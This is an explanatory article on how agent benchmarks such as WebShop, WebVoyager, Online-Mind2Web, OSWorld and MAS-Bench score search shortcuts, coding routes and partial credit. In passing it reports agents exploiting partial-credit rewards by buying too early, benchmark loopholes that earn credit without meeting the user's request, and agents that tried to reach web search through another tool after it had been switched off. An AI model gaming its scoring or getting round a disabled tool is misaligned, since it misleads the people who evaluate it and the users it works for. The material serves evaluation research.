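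An assistant can also get facts wrong. *SIA* warns that shopping assistants without detailed knowledge of a platform's products, promotions and stock tend to invent such information. Meituan had people review how an existing version of Xiaotuan and a retrained one answered 1,000 real requests. The share of answers with an unsupported main conclusion or key factual claim was 6.9 percentage points lower for the retrained version, so it was at least 6.9% for the old one. If an app agent repeats a made-up price or rating, an outcome check that compares its answer with the app's data will find the error. A judge that sees only screenshots might accept the assistant's text as evidence.

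Finally, a search can't by itself change a setting, send a message or make a payment. Booking.com's search connector for the AI model Claude, which works outside the app, has a similar limit. According to *About Booking.com Connector*, it returns property information and links but can't complete a booking, change a reservation or process a payment. An agent that stopped after such a search would fail a booking task, and an outcome check would find no booking.

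### When an AI response moves the target

AI features can also interfere with an agent that is using the interface correctly. In one run that Sui and colleagues illustrate, the agent was trying to open a cinema in a list and chose the right position from its screenshot. Before the tap reached the phone, the app inserted an AI response into the page, which pushed the cinema further down. The tap landed on another item and opened the wrong page, so the agent needed extra steps to get back.

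Slow models are more likely to have this problem, because the page has more time to change. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in the test, took 14.7 seconds per step on average, while the GUI-specialised Step-GUI-30A3 took 2.0. AI search could therefore save a slow general-purpose model some steps but also make it miss a tap when a written answer appears late.

An agent could reduce the risk by checking the screen again just before it taps. MobiAgent already does something similar when it replays earlier actions. Before it repeats a tap, it checks whether the content at the stored position has changed, and if so, it lets the model decide what to do. Zhang and colleagues describe this check only for replayed actions, so it wouldn't protect a new tap.

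The missed tap doesn't affect the result of an outcome check if the agent recovers in time. Otherwise, the run counts as a failure even though the agent had identified the right cinema.

### Assistants that complete the task

By late 2026, some in-app assistants could carry out actions that used to require the interface. An Amazon page updated on 29 October 2026 lists more than 100 everyday actions that the company's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, can perform. It can create shopping lists, skip a subscription delivery, update delivery instructions and add products to the cart. If a customer asks for their favorite protein bars, for example, the assistant puts them in the cart and the customer only has to confirm the order.

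The assistant can also complete some purchases. According to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (May 2026), Auto-Buy purchases a product when it reaches a price the customer has set, while Scheduled Actions can add products to the cart for the customer to review before checkout. Amazon also offers a "Buy For Me" button for some products from other stores. When the customer presses it, Amazon completes the purchase on the other store's site using the customer's payment and delivery details.

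These functions extend the search shortcut to tasks that change something in the app. A benchmark task such as "change my delivery instructions" is meant to test whether an agent can find the right page, fill in the form and save it. With Amazon's assistant, the agent may only need to pass on the request and confirm the result. The run would still pass an outcome check, because the new delivery instructions would be in place, even though Amazon's software carried out most of the steps.

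The agent may still have to find the right place to type. Amazon's main search bar recognises questions and passes them to the assistant. The company's examples for the search bar include "Where is my order?" and "Compare Kindles", but none is a request to change anything. An agent that typed "add milk to my cart" there might get only a list of milk products, and might have to open the separate chat window instead.

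## WebShop: buying the first result for the whole instruction

Zhang and colleagues noticed the search shortcut in two models but didn't measure how much it helped. Three years earlier, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) at Princeton University had created *WebShop*, a simulated online shop for testing AI agents. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that pastes the whole instruction into the search box and buys the first result. The program does this on every task, so its scores show how well the shortcut alone could do with an ordinary keyword search.

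### The shop and its search engine

The shop contains 1.18 million real products copied from Amazon, including clothes, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. An agent can type a query, page through the results, open a product, read its description, choose options such as size or color, and press "Buy", which ends the run. There are no filters or sorting controls. The shortcut therefore skips rewording the query, comparing products and choosing options.

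Crowd workers wrote 12,087 instructions averaging 15.9 words, about as long as the hotel request. Each worker saw one product, the target, and described it without copying its full title. One instruction is to find black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain and have puffy soles, for less than 90 dollars. The price limit is always higher than the target's price.

The search engine ranks products with BM25, a keyword formula that, like TF-IDF, gives more weight to rare words. BM25 also adds less to a product's score each time a word repeats and adjusts for the length of the product's text. The engine searches titles, descriptions and options but not prices, and it returns the top 50 products, ten to a page.

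### The rule and its results

Yao and colleagues call their program the rule baseline. It takes three actions:

1. It searches for the exact text of the instruction.
2. It opens the first product in the results.
3. It buys that product without choosing any options.

The researchers expected buying the first result to earn some credit, because the search engine does the "heavy lifting", but to do badly overall. They compared it with agents trained on 1,012 recorded human runs. In these agents, one small language model wrote the queries and another decided what to click. The researchers then trained some of the agents further with reinforcement learning, using the benchmark's scoring formula as the reward. Crowd workers also attempted the 500 test instructions, and the researchers classed the best workers as experts.

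| | Score (out of 100) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Agent trained on human runs | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

The score is a completion score, so it includes partial credit.

The people in this comparison were told not to use the shortcut. Their guide lists pasting in the whole instruction and always clicking the first item as habits that often lead to low scores. Even so, the weakest worker in the expert group scored 45.8 with a success rate of 10%, almost the same as the rule's results. The researchers attribute many of the workers' failures to impatience, and say some people bought the first product they opened.

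### What a partly correct purchase earns

Each purchase earns a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = type × (attributes matched + options matched + price met) / (attributes required + options required + 1)

"Price met" is 1 if the product is within the limit and 0 otherwise. Attributes are properties such as "waterproof", which the software stores for each product but doesn't show to the agent. The type factor is 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0, depending on how well the product's title and category match the target's. This factor prevents an agent from earning much for buying the wrong kind of product, for example plant-based meat when the user asked for butter, even if both are "cruelty-free". The completion score is the average reward multiplied by 100.

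The sneaker instruction has two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the color) and a price limit. Suppose the first result is a waterproof sneaker with soft soles for $80, and the program buys it without choosing a color. The reward is

1 × (2 + 0 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 3/4.

The user may get shoes in the wrong color. The purchase still counts as 75 points in the average completion score, but it adds nothing to the success rate.

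The program gets no credit for the color even if the product's title contains the words "black and blue". Yang (2023) explains in *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World* that the original formula doesn't reward a required option that is mentioned on the product page but not selected. Workers must likewise follow a guide that has them select the option even if the title already mentions it. The program never selects an option, so it can fully succeed only when the instruction doesn't require one.

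Yao and colleagues also report the average for each part of the reward:

| | Rule baseline | Agent with reinforcement learning | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 66.6 | 74.0 | 81.8 |
| Options | 0.0 | 38.9 | 73.9 |
| Type | 80.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 |
| Price | 86.0 | 88.7 | 97.7 |

The search engine ignores prices and the program never checks them, yet 86% of its purchases were within the price limit because most of the first results happened to be cheap enough. This luck raises the completion score every time it occurs, but it counts towards the success rate only when the purchase also meets all the other conditions.

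Partial credit therefore makes the shortcut look closer to careful shopping than it is. The rule's completion score was 56% of the experts', but its success rate, which counts only purchases that satisfy the whole request, was 16% of theirs.

Reinforcement learning cut the trained agent's average run from 9.4 pages to 4.5. Afterwards it made one search and opened one product per run, like the rule that buys the first result. Its attribute, type and price scores rose, but its option score fell from 45.2 to 38.9. The completion score rose by 2.5 points, while the success rate stayed about the same. The researchers say the agent became more "greedy" and suggest rewarding exploration. The reward formula probably contributed, since a quick purchase that meets three of four conditions earns three quarters of the full reward.

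The scoring software can also give too little credit, because it requires exact matches. A product described as "easy carry", for example, gets no credit for "lightweight". When the researchers scored 100 expert runs by hand, the average rose from 81.5 to 89.9. Yang, who had worked on the benchmark, wrote a revised formula that recognizes synonyms and searches the whole product page, which brought the experts' average to 87.7. But the revised formula could also raise the shortcut's score, because a program that selects no options could earn points for them whenever the right words were in the title.

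### Whether the long query was to blame

The rule searches for the whole instruction and buys the first result without checking it. Both steps are questionable. Yao and colleagues tested the effect of the query in several ways.

The researchers first used the instruction as the search query. The target product was on the first page of results nearly a third of the time, but more than half the time it wasn't among the 50 results. They conclude that an agent needs to write better queries.

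Their other experiments suggest that the query mattered less than this implies. In one, they replaced the queries of the agent trained on human runs with the full instruction, and its score and success rate each fell by only about three points.

In another experiment, they instead replaced the choosing with a program, the "choice oracle", that can read the hidden scoring information. For a given query, it tries every product in the results with every combination of options and buys the best one. It succeeded on 85.4% of the tasks with the full instruction as its query, and on 87.8% with the last query that a human expert had typed. With the full instruction as the query, the success rate was therefore 9.6% or 85.4%, depending on how the program chose from the results.

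No real agent could work like the oracle, which knows the answers and takes hundreds or thousands of steps per task. But its results show that the long query usually brought up at least one suitable product, which often wasn't the target. If the target was missing from the search results on more than half of the test tasks, at least 35 of every 100 tasks must have had a different product that met all the conditions.

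So the rule's main weakness was that it bought without checking. AI search can do some of that checking for an agent. With only keyword search, an agent can still type the whole request and do well if it compares the results and chooses the options itself. The drop that Zhang and colleagues saw in apps with only keyword search could therefore have come partly from what GPT-5 and Gemini did after the search.

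### The same rule on Amazon and eBay

Yao and colleagues also ran the rule and their trained agents on amazon.com and ebay.com, using 100 of the test instructions. Software converted each live page into the format used in the simulated shop. The agents searched and opened products on the real sites, but their clicks on options and "Buy" stayed inside the researchers' software, so they bought nothing. People scored the runs with the same formula.

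| | Amazon: score | Amazon: success rate | eBay: score | eBay: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | 45.8 | 19% | 31.7 | 7% |
| Agent with reinforcement learning | 65.9 | 25% | 62.3 | 21% |
| Human workers | 88.2 | 65% | 79.7 | 40% |

The rule succeeded almost three times as often on Amazon as on eBay with the same program and queries. The researchers found that eBay's search engine seemed weaker and sometimes returned nothing for a long instruction. The trained agent, which wrote its own queries, had a success rate only four percentage points lower on eBay than on Amazon.

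This earlier result is similar to the MobiFlow observation that the shortcut works in some apps and fails in others. It has one advantage over that test, because a fixed program behaves the same way on both sites. However, the sites differ in more than their search engines. eBay doesn't allow some of the products in the instructions, such as certain foods, and the human success rate was also much lower there. With only 100 instructions, chance could have shifted each success rate by several points.

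The comparison between Amazon and the simulated shop is harder to interpret. The rule's success rate was about twice as high on Amazon (19% against 9.6%), but its completion score was almost the same (45.8 against 45.6). The researchers think the higher success rate is probably due to Amazon's better search engine. However, the rule's attribute score fell from 66.6 in the simulated shop to 45.6 on Amazon, and its type score fell from 80.5 to 66.2. Both scores should have risen if Amazon's first results were better.

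The option score rose from 0 to 38.0, even though the program still didn't choose any options. Some Amazon pages may have opened with the right size or color already selected, or the people scoring the runs may have given credit for options named in the title. Either would raise the success rate without better search results. The completion score doesn't reflect these changes because the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

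### Agents on WebShop since 2022

Newer agents have surpassed the trained agents of 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's success rate from 37% to over 85% and shortened its average run from more than seven actions to about four. Four actions are enough to search, open a product, choose one option and buy, which is one more action than the rule takes. A short run therefore does not by itself show that an agent has skipped something important.

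Recent results aren't always comparable with those from 2022, because many researchers use a smaller shop. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes a version with 1,000 products, instructions generated by software and a limit of 15 steps. The right product should be much easier to find among so few.

The gap between partial credit and full success is still there. In *ARLArena* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the task reached a completion score of 93.4 and a success rate of 84.0%. GPT-5.2, without that training, got 26.56 on both measures, so it earned no partial credit and probably bought nothing when it didn't find a perfect match. The 2022 rule had a much higher completion score than GPT-5.2 but succeeded about a third as often. The two may have used different versions of the shop,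 but the comparison shows how strongly a completion score can favor an agent that always buys something.

An experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect. The researchers had several AI models debate and vote on what to do. In a second version, they also told the models that partial rewards were available and instructed them to finish early and accept a good-enough product. The completion score rose from 34.65 to 61.53, but the success rate rose only from 22.65% to 28.51%. The second version changed several instructions at once, so telling the models about partial rewards may not explain the whole increase.

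More recent agents still often buy too soon. *HarnessX* (2026) sorts their failures on WebShop into groups. In the largest, with 46% of the total, the agent chose a product from the wrong category or settled for a weak match before comparing alternatives.

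## WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web: testing a benchmark with a search-only agent

In WebShop, a program that bought the first result served as a baseline for other agents. In 2025, a group at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley used an equally simple agent to test a benchmark itself. They tested WebVoyager, then the most widely used test of agents on live websites, where developers had reported success rates close to 90%. *An Illusion of Progress* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that a single Google search could solve about half of WebVoyager's tasks.

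The agent in this test is a search-only baseline, a deliberately simple agent that can only search and open results. Researchers run one to see how many of a benchmark's tasks can be solved by search alone.

### The tasks in WebVoyager

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 popular websites, including Amazon, Booking.com, ESPN and Google Search. The researchers rewrote some tasks from an older benchmark, Mind2Web, and had GPT-4 Turbo generate more in the same style. One task is to count the NBA teams and list those with "New" in their names. Another is to find the cheapest hotel room in Jakarta for three nights from 1 January.

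The rules allowed web search on any task. One of the agent's seven actions was to jump to Google, which the researchers included for agents that get stuck on a site. The success rate also didn't depend on the route an agent took. An agent could leave ESPN, find the list of NBA teams through Google and still be counted as successful.

He and colleagues also tested GPT-4 (All Tools), a version of ChatGPT that relied on Bing search and couldn't click or sort on many sites. It completed 30.8% of the tasks, compared with 59.1% for the researchers' own agent. It completed 60.5% of the Google Search tasks but only 2.4% of the Google Flights tasks, which require entering dates and comparing current fares. The researchers concluded that agents need to interact with websites directly. But the result also showed that an agent could complete nearly a third of the tasks mainly by using a search engine.

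### What the search-only agent solved

Xue and colleagues' agent takes two steps:

1. It writes a query for Google Search.
2. It opens one of the links in the results and checks whether the page contains the answer.

The agent does nothing else on the site, so it can't fill in a form, set a filter or use the site's own search box. The researchers ran it on 100 WebVoyager tasks, chosen at random across the 15 sites, and judged the results by hand. It solved 51. The margin of error for a sample this size is about ten percentage points either way.

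This result shows that search can solve about half of the tasks, but not that the agents with scores near 90% solved them that way. Those agents may have used the menus and filters on tasks that a Google query would also have solved. Finding out would require examining their trajectories or rerunning the agents without search.

The baseline does limit how much of a high score a single Google query could explain. If an agent's success rate is a and the baseline's is s on the same tasks, the agent must have solved at least

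(a − s) / (1 − s)

of the tasks that the baseline failed. For a success rate of 90%, this is (0.90 − 0.51) / 0.49, or about 80%. For the 59.1% that He and colleagues reported, it is only about 17%. An agent with a score near 90% would therefore have needed much more than the naive agent's method, while most of the 59.1% could in principle have come from it. An agent that tries several queries might solve more than 51%, so the baseline is a minimum for what search can do.

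The calculation also assumes that the scores are correct, which Xue and colleagues doubt. WebVoyager's automatic judge reads the agent's final answer and often accepts invented details. With GPT-4o as the judge, its verdicts matched those of human annotators in only 73.9% of runs on average. Browser Use, a company whose agent scored near 90%, also called the default judge "not good". The company reviewed unclear cases by hand and removed outdated tasks. The high scores may therefore have several causes, and the search-only test measures just one of them.

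### Building a benchmark that is harder to search

Xue and colleagues then created Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. They started by checking 650 random tasks from Mind2Web, which crowd workers had written for real sites. In 47% of cases, the task no longer worked or the recorded solution was out of date. They also excluded ambiguous tasks and sites with strong bot protection.

The final set contains 167 original Mind2Web tasks, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from a live version of Mind2Web and 75 new ones for high-traffic sites. The researchers set the difficulty of each task by the number of steps a human annotator needed:

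- Easy tasks took up to 5 steps (83 tasks).
- Medium tasks took 6 to 10 steps (143 tasks).
- Hard tasks took 11 or more steps (74 tasks).

The researchers ran the search-only agent on 100 tasks (33 easy, 34 medium and 33 hard), and it solved 22% of them. The table compares it with three of the full web agents they tested on all 300 tasks. The full agents' scores by difficulty come from Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* (2026), an overview of published results.

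| Success rate (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-only agent | nearly 50 | 18 | 3 | 22 |
| Agent-E | 49.4 | 26.6 | 6.8 | 28.0 |
| SeeAct | 60.2 | 25.2 | 8.1 | 30.7 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90.4 | 49.0 | 32.4 | 56.3 |

The sample has a larger share of hard tasks and a smaller share of medium ones than the full benchmark, but weighting the three rates by the number of tasks the benchmark has at each difficulty level still gives about 22%.

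On easy tasks, the search-only agent did about as well as Agent-E, which could click, type and move around the sites. The comparison is rough, because the search-only agent tried only 33 easy tasks and could use Google, while the researchers told Agent-E not to use it. But the result suggests that a success rate of 50% on easy tasks is weak evidence that an agent can operate a website.

The search-only agent solved one of the 33 hard tasks. Many tasks in Online-Mind2Web end in a filtered or sorted list on a particular site, which Google usually can't produce. One task is to browse used Audi cars made before 2015 on the car-pricing site KBB and sort them by lowest price. By contrast, a single help page might be enough for the task of finding out what to do after losing an item on a Megabus coach.

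The search-only agent solved about half of the easy tasks in Online-Mind2Web, roughly the same share as in WebVoyager, whose tasks Xue and colleagues describe as mostly easy. Its low overall score on Online-Mind2Web therefore depends partly on task length.

Step counts measure difficulty imperfectly, though, because they depend on the route the annotator took. The Hong Kong hotel search would count as hard because it took twelve actions. If the site then added an AI search that accepted the whole request, the task would become much shorter but still be labeled hard.

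### A fixed starting page and a ban on Google

Xue and colleagues wanted their main test to measure how well agents navigate websites, so they started each run on the website named in the task and told the agents in the prompt not to use Google Search.

People judged every run by the six agents tested. OpenAI's Operator scored highest at 61.3%, followed by Claude Computer Use 3.7 at 56.3%. The other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. These agents date from early 2025, and newer ones have scored far higher.

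The researchers don't report a second run with Google allowed, so the effect of the ban is unknown. Operator scored far below the scores near 90% that developers had reported on WebVoyager, but the tasks and the judging had also changed.

The fixed starting page also makes it more likely that all agents work on the same site, though it can't keep them there. The OSU NLP Group, which runs the official leaderboard, still requires it because agents that start from Google may end up on different websites, where the same task can be easier or harder.

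A ban in the prompt works only if the agent obeys it. The agent might forget the instruction during a long run, or take a ban on one search engine literally and use Bing instead. Researchers can check the trajectories for visits to search engines, or they can make search unavailable. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, compares five models on the same 26 tasks with and without a search tool, eight times each way and with identical budgets. The difference between the two sets of runs shows what access to search adds, which a ban alone can't show.

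Removing the tool is harder for a web agent, because any browser that can open Booking.com can normally open Google too. The researchers would have to block search engines. OpenAI also used a blocklist when it tested GPT-5.4 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, but that list blocked websites that contained the benchmark's answers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*.

Technical restrictions can also fail. In the experiments for *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the researchers switched off an agent's web search but later found that it could still search through another tool. Their logs showed attempts to do so in 15 of 8,424 runs, and they excluded every block of runs that included such an attempt.

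### The site's own search box

The ban on Google doesn't cover the websites' own search boxes. An agent that starts on a shopping site can still type the whole task into the site's search box, which is the shortcut Zhang and colleagues noticed in phone apps.

Xue and colleagues found similar behavior in their test, where agents other than Operator relied too heavily on keyword searches. When asked to find the lowest-priced Samsung or LG monitor between 27 and 32 inches with a 4K IPS display, three agents each entered a single loosely worded query, which the researchers present as an example of hasty searching. They don't report how often this happened or how it affected the scores.

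Operator made better use of filters, but errors in filtering and sorting still accounted for 57.7% of its failures. For example, when it looked for used Mercedes cars from 2004 to 2012, it set the range to 2001 to 2012.

Xue and colleagues dealt with the site's own search box through their automatic judge, WebJudge, an early process check by an AI model. The model receives the agent's actions and selected screenshots. They instructed it to treat "a search with all requirements as input" as a failure when a condition should be set with a filter, because such a search can't guarantee that every result meets the conditions. The exception is a page that already shows all the available items, where the agent can pick the right one.

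This rule makes sense for keyword search but can be too strict when a site has AI search. Like the strict milestones in the earlier hotel example, it could penalize an agent that found a suitable hotel through search, even if the agent confirmed every condition on the hotel's page. The rule would be easier to defend if the task were to show a list of all suitable hotels, since one correct result is little evidence that the rest are correct.

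### What a web search baseline can't show about apps

Testing a search-only agent that uses Google measures something different from testing one that uses an app's own search. Google can find public pages across many websites, but its results often don't show which rooms are free on particular nights or what is in a user's account. An app's search covers only that app, though it may have current prices and availability.

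A task can therefore be easy with one kind of search and impossible with the other. Google can find the number of NBA teams without ESPN's search box. For the hotel task, Google might return a page about hotels in Hong Kong, while a travel app's AI search might also apply the dates and price limit. The 51% and 22% scores don't show how many tasks an agent could solve with in-app search, so they can't replace the measurement missing from the MobiFlow test. The closest match to that measurement is WebShop's rule of buying the first result, because it uses the shop's own search.

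Banning either kind of search also makes a test less like real use. Xue and colleagues wanted Online-Mind2Web to approximate how people use web agents, and people who need a fact from a website often start with Google. The ban makes sense for testing navigation, but the score may underestimate what the agent could do for a user.

### Both benchmarks in 2026

By late 2025, WebVoyager was too easy to distinguish between the best agents. In *Surfer 2*, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) reported that their agent succeeded on 97.1% of tasks. Given ten attempts at each task, it completed every task at least once, "effectively saturating" the benchmark. They used a version with 590 tasks and moved those that depended on Google to Bing, so web search was still part of the test.

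The choice of tasks can change a score considerably. *Back to Basics* (2026) removed 107 WebVoyager tasks that were outdated or that no agent could complete from the researchers' network. One of the paper's agents scored 60.3% on the full set and 69.2% on the remaining 536 tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, where only 20 tasks were removed, the same agent's score rose from 25.7% to 26.1%.

Scores on Online-Mind2Web have also risen above 90%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4, which used only screenshots. The same month, Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* reported 97% for Browser Use's agent, or 291 of the 300 tasks. By the earlier formula, an agent with that score must have solved about 96% of the tasks that the search-only agent would fail, so a single Google query can't explain the result.

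But other shortcuts might explain part of it. Browser Use's biggest improvement came from letting its agent write Python code to read web pages and extract data, in addition to clicking and typing. The company also replaced WebJudge, because a judge that relies on screenshots can mistake data extracted by code for invented facts. Browser Use's instructions to its own judge begin with the principle "Outcome over journey", so a run that finds a suitable hotel through the site's search box should pass. WebJudge's rule on filters could fail the same run. Some papers, including *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026), still apply that rule.

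An agent's score can depend heavily on the judge. Steel.dev lists Yutori's Navigator agent at 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with WebJudge. Judges can also disagree about a single run. Browser Use describes a run in which an agent couldn't open the page it needed without logging in, so it used a similar public page instead. Five judges passed the run and six failed it.

The software around the model also affects the score. On Princeton University's leaderboard page, *Online Mind2Web*, GPT-5 scored 42.33% in one agent and 32.00% in another. The first figure is the highest on the page. But the Princeton team has paused its updates and lists only models from 2025, so the scores don't show how well current models would do under the same conditions.

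Müller argues that the field needs harder benchmarks, and his company, Browser Use, now ranks models on its own set of 180 live-web tasks. Its *Best model for browser agents* (2026), updated on 29 October, lists GPT-6.1 Sol first with 81.3 out of 100. The score measures completion against a weighted list of requirements and is not a success rate.

Nobody appears to have published a search-only score for the new benchmark or to have rerun Xue and colleagues' agent on Online-Mind2Web with a 2026 model. A newer model would probably write better queries and choose better links, so search alone might now solve more than 22% of the tasks.

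## OSWorld and MAS-Bench: when skipping the interface is allowed and counted

Xue and colleagues wanted to measure navigation, so they told agents not to use Google. Two other benchmarks let agents skip parts of the interface. In OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, an agent can run a command instead of clicking through menus and get the same score. MAS-Bench, a test on phones, gives agents a list of ready-made shortcuts and counts how often they use them. Neither benchmark tests in-app AI search, but both include measurements of how skipping the interface affects scores.

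### How much of OSWorld needs the interface

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 369 tasks that run on virtual machines. Most of the tasks use common desktop apps such as the office suite LibreOffice, the browser Chrome and the image editor GIMP. Testers usually leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. After each run, a script written for that task checks the final state of the machine, so the agent's route doesn't affect the score. The team released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025.

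The research group Epoch AI reviewed the tasks one by one and found that about 15% need only a terminal, a window for typing commands. One such task is to force-quit a frozen LibreOffice window "from the command line", so a command is clearly the intended route. The intended route is less clear for other tasks, such as installing an extension in the code editor VS Code, which an agent can do with one command or a few clicks.

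A further 30% of tasks are meant to be done through the interface, but terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of that work. One task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in LibreOffice, but an agent can produce the same spreadsheet by finding the file and editing it with a short script.

Together, these two groups make up almost half of the benchmark. The percentages are Epoch AI's judgments of what is possible, based on one reviewer classifying all the tasks and a second checking a random sample. Epoch AI also saw agents take the scripted route, but didn't count how often. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 installed two Python packages to build a table of contact details, even though the testers hadn't given it a tool for running code.

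### Coding agents on the same tasks

The blog post *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (May 2026) describes a more direct test. It used two coding agents (AI models set up to write code and run commands), OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Each received the OSWorld-Verified tasks unchanged, with no added software for controlling the interface. The table compares their scores with those of the same models working through the screen.

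| Success rate | Through the screen | Coding agent, official check | Coding agent, after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

Under the official check, the coding agents completed about two thirds as many tasks as the screen-based ones. The audit added about 18 points to each score by overturning well over a third of their recorded failures.

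Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 57 failed runs by other agents on OSWorld-Verified and found that the scripts had wrongly rejected a valid solution in 14% of them. The audit of the coding agents may have been more lenient than this one. But the scripts may also favor agents that use the interface, even though they check outcomes, because some scripts look for the exact state that the intended clicks would leave behind.

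The audit covered only the coding agents, so the 71.8% and 78.7% for GPT-5.5 aren't directly comparable. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveBench*, ran a fairer comparison on OSWorld. They tested GPT-5.5 on the same tasks under two setups, one with only commands and code and no view of the screen, and the other with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. An AI judge with access to the virtual machine scored each attempt by whether it achieved what the user wanted, and the researchers reviewed the judge's reasoning by hand.

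The coding agent, which never saw the screen, completed 79.1% of the tasks, and the screen-based agent completed 77.3%. A gap that small could be chance, but the coding agent clearly took fewer turns, averaging 14.3 per task against 29.0. On spreadsheet tasks, where their success rates were similar, it averaged 9.8 turns against 30.3. The screen-based agent did better on word-processing tasks, completing 87.0% against 78.3%.

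The 79.1% far exceeds the share of tasks that Epoch AI had classified as possible with little or no interface use. The coding agent could control the browser through code, which may explain part of the difference. Newer models may also find scripted routes that the two reviewers hadn't thought of.

A high OSWorld score alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can operate a graphical interface. But as with the search-only agent on WebVoyager, this doesn't show how the top agents earned their scores. GPT-5.5 reached 77.3% using only the screen, so it evidently could operate the interface.

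### How the leaderboard separates the entries

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the OSWorld team's workbook of verified results as of 7 August. One table lists only models that had neither coding actions nor access to the screen's structure (the accessibility tree). Claude Fable 5 leads it with a success rate of 86.0%. A second table lists all verified results and shows whether each entry had coding actions, the accessibility tree or several attempts per task. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which used coding actions, leads it with 90.2%.

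Some models have scores both with and without the ability to run code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% using only the screen and 81.5% in an agent, built by the company Pointer, that could also run code. Pointer's software may also have changed how the model planned or checked its work, so the 9.4-point difference can't be attributed to code alone.

The columns record which tools an entry had, but not how it used them to complete the task. A model with only a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal and type a command. Search shortcuts are even harder to distinguish by available tools, because typing into a search box is an ordinary interface action. GPT-5 and Gemini would have belonged in the interface-only table no matter how much of the task they did by typing.

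Some reports give more detail than a yes-or-no column. *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* (2025) covers a version of OSWorld in which agents can call software tools as well as click, and lists each agent's tool invocation rate next to its accuracy. Epoch AI's data for OSWorld 2.0, the harder successor, include each run's tool setting, step budget and estimated cost. Developers can also disclose the difference themselves, as in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which notes that its agent combines the interface with commands while the main official baselines for OSWorld 2.0 typically use only the interface.

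*OSWorld 2.0* keeps outcome checks so that different valid methods can succeed. It also describes a search for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked, for example by manipulating files, APIs or browser storage. In one example, the task is to find the shortest walking route, but a check of only the stops would also accept a driving route. This would count as a loophole because the user gets the wrong directions, regardless of how the agent produced them.

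### The ready-made shortcuts in MAS-Bench

The 139 tasks in *MAS-Bench* use 11 Android apps, including Amazon, Booking.com, Gmail and Google Maps. Of these tasks, 92 stay within one app and 47 cross between apps. The researchers prepared 88 shortcuts of three kinds:

- 70 deep links, which are addresses that open a particular page in an app, such as Amazon's results for a given query.
- 11 APIs, which are commands that trigger a function directly, such as opening the shopping cart.
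- 7 scripts, each of which carries out a common series of actions in one step.

An agent can complete every task through the interface, and no single shortcut completes a whole task. Before a run, software selects the shortcuts for the apps named in the instruction and adds their descriptions to the model's prompt. At each step, the model chooses whether to call a shortcut or use the screen.

Two of the benchmark's measures describe how much an agent relied on shortcuts:

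shortcut calls per task = total shortcut calls / number of tasks

shortcut-to-interface ratio = shortcut calls / interface actions

If an agent opens a page of hotels with one deep link and then taps six times, it has made one shortcut call, and its ratio of shortcut calls to screen actions is 1/6, or about 0.17. If it uses only the screen, both figures are 0. The share of shortcut calls that worked and the step ratio on completed tasks show whether the shortcuts helped. The step ratio compares the agent's steps with those in the fastest person's interface-only run.

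The researchers ran an existing agent, MobileAgentV2, with and without the shortcuts. Both versions used Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same tasks.

| | Interface only | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 35.2% | 63.3% |
| Steps per task | 19.3 | 12.9 |
| Step ratio on completed tasks | 1.12 | 0.69 |
| Time per task | 23 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Shortcut calls per task | 0 | 1.95 |
| Shortcut-to-interface ratio | 0 | 0.34 |

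With about two shortcut calls per task, the agent took a third fewer steps and its success rate rose by 28 percentage points. The gain was larger on tasks that cross between apps (from 17.0% to 61.7%) than on tasks within one app (from 44.6% to 64.1%). The step ratios are slightly harder to compare, because each covers only the tasks that version of the agent completed.

The MobiFlow test lacks this kind of comparison, and the 28 points are not a substitute for the missing figure. The researchers had checked that their shortcuts worked across at least five versions of each app, and AI search is less dependable than those shortcuts.

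Shortcuts also changed which agent scored higher. Without them, the agent T3A, also running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat MobileAgentV2 by 45.3% to 35.2%. With them, MobileAgentV2 won by 63.3% to 55.4%. Someone choosing between the two would need to know whether their apps have these shortcuts.

Shortcuts helped some GUI-specialised models more than others. MAI-UI-8B improved from 48.9% to 58.3%, but ScaleCUA-32B never called a shortcut and scored slightly lower with them in its prompt. The general-purpose GLM-4.5V reached the highest success rate, 68.3%, up from 52.6%.

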